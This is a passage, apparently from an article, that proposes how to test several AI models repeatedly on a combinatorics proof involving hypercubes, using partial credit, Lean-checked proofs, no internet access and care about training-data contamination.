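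Each combination of model and assignment needs several runs, because one failure and one success are not real evidence that one model is better. Five successes in ten runs for a newer model and none in ten for an older one would be. If the two were equally good, all five successes would fall to the newer model less than 2% of the time. Testing four models on two assignments, ten times each, takes 80 runs. At a couple of hours per run, the time Opus 5.5 reportedly needed, that is about 160 hours of model time, and the runs can be done in parallel.

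A single mark for success or failure would waste much of the information. It would be better to record separately whether a run

- proposes dividing the words into hypercubes,
- notices that links between hypercubes must not share a word,
- proves the all-even theorem,
- proves the theorem for one odd multiplicity.

An older model might find the hypercubes as often as Opus 5.5 and then fail at the linking lemma. That would mean the models had improved at carrying out a long argument, not at having the idea. Lean can check proofs of the complete theorem. Verhoeff's code already contains the exact statement, so the organizers could give it to every model and count only proofs that Lean's kernel accepts. This would exclude the convincing but wrong proofs that Portegies warns about.

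The runs must have no internet access, because the short proof has been public since October. The proof may also be in the training data of newer models, so testing them would require a different problem. Using several problems would be better in any case, since a model can happen to be good at one.

The result for Fable 5.1 with the September assignment would be the most informative. If Fable 5.1 finds the hypercubes about as often as Opus 5.5 does, the change of assignment explains the breakthrough. If it rarely finds them, Anthropic's newest model was better at this kind of mathematics than its general scores suggest. If Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 fail every time, even with the September assignment, a better request in March would probably not have produced the proof.
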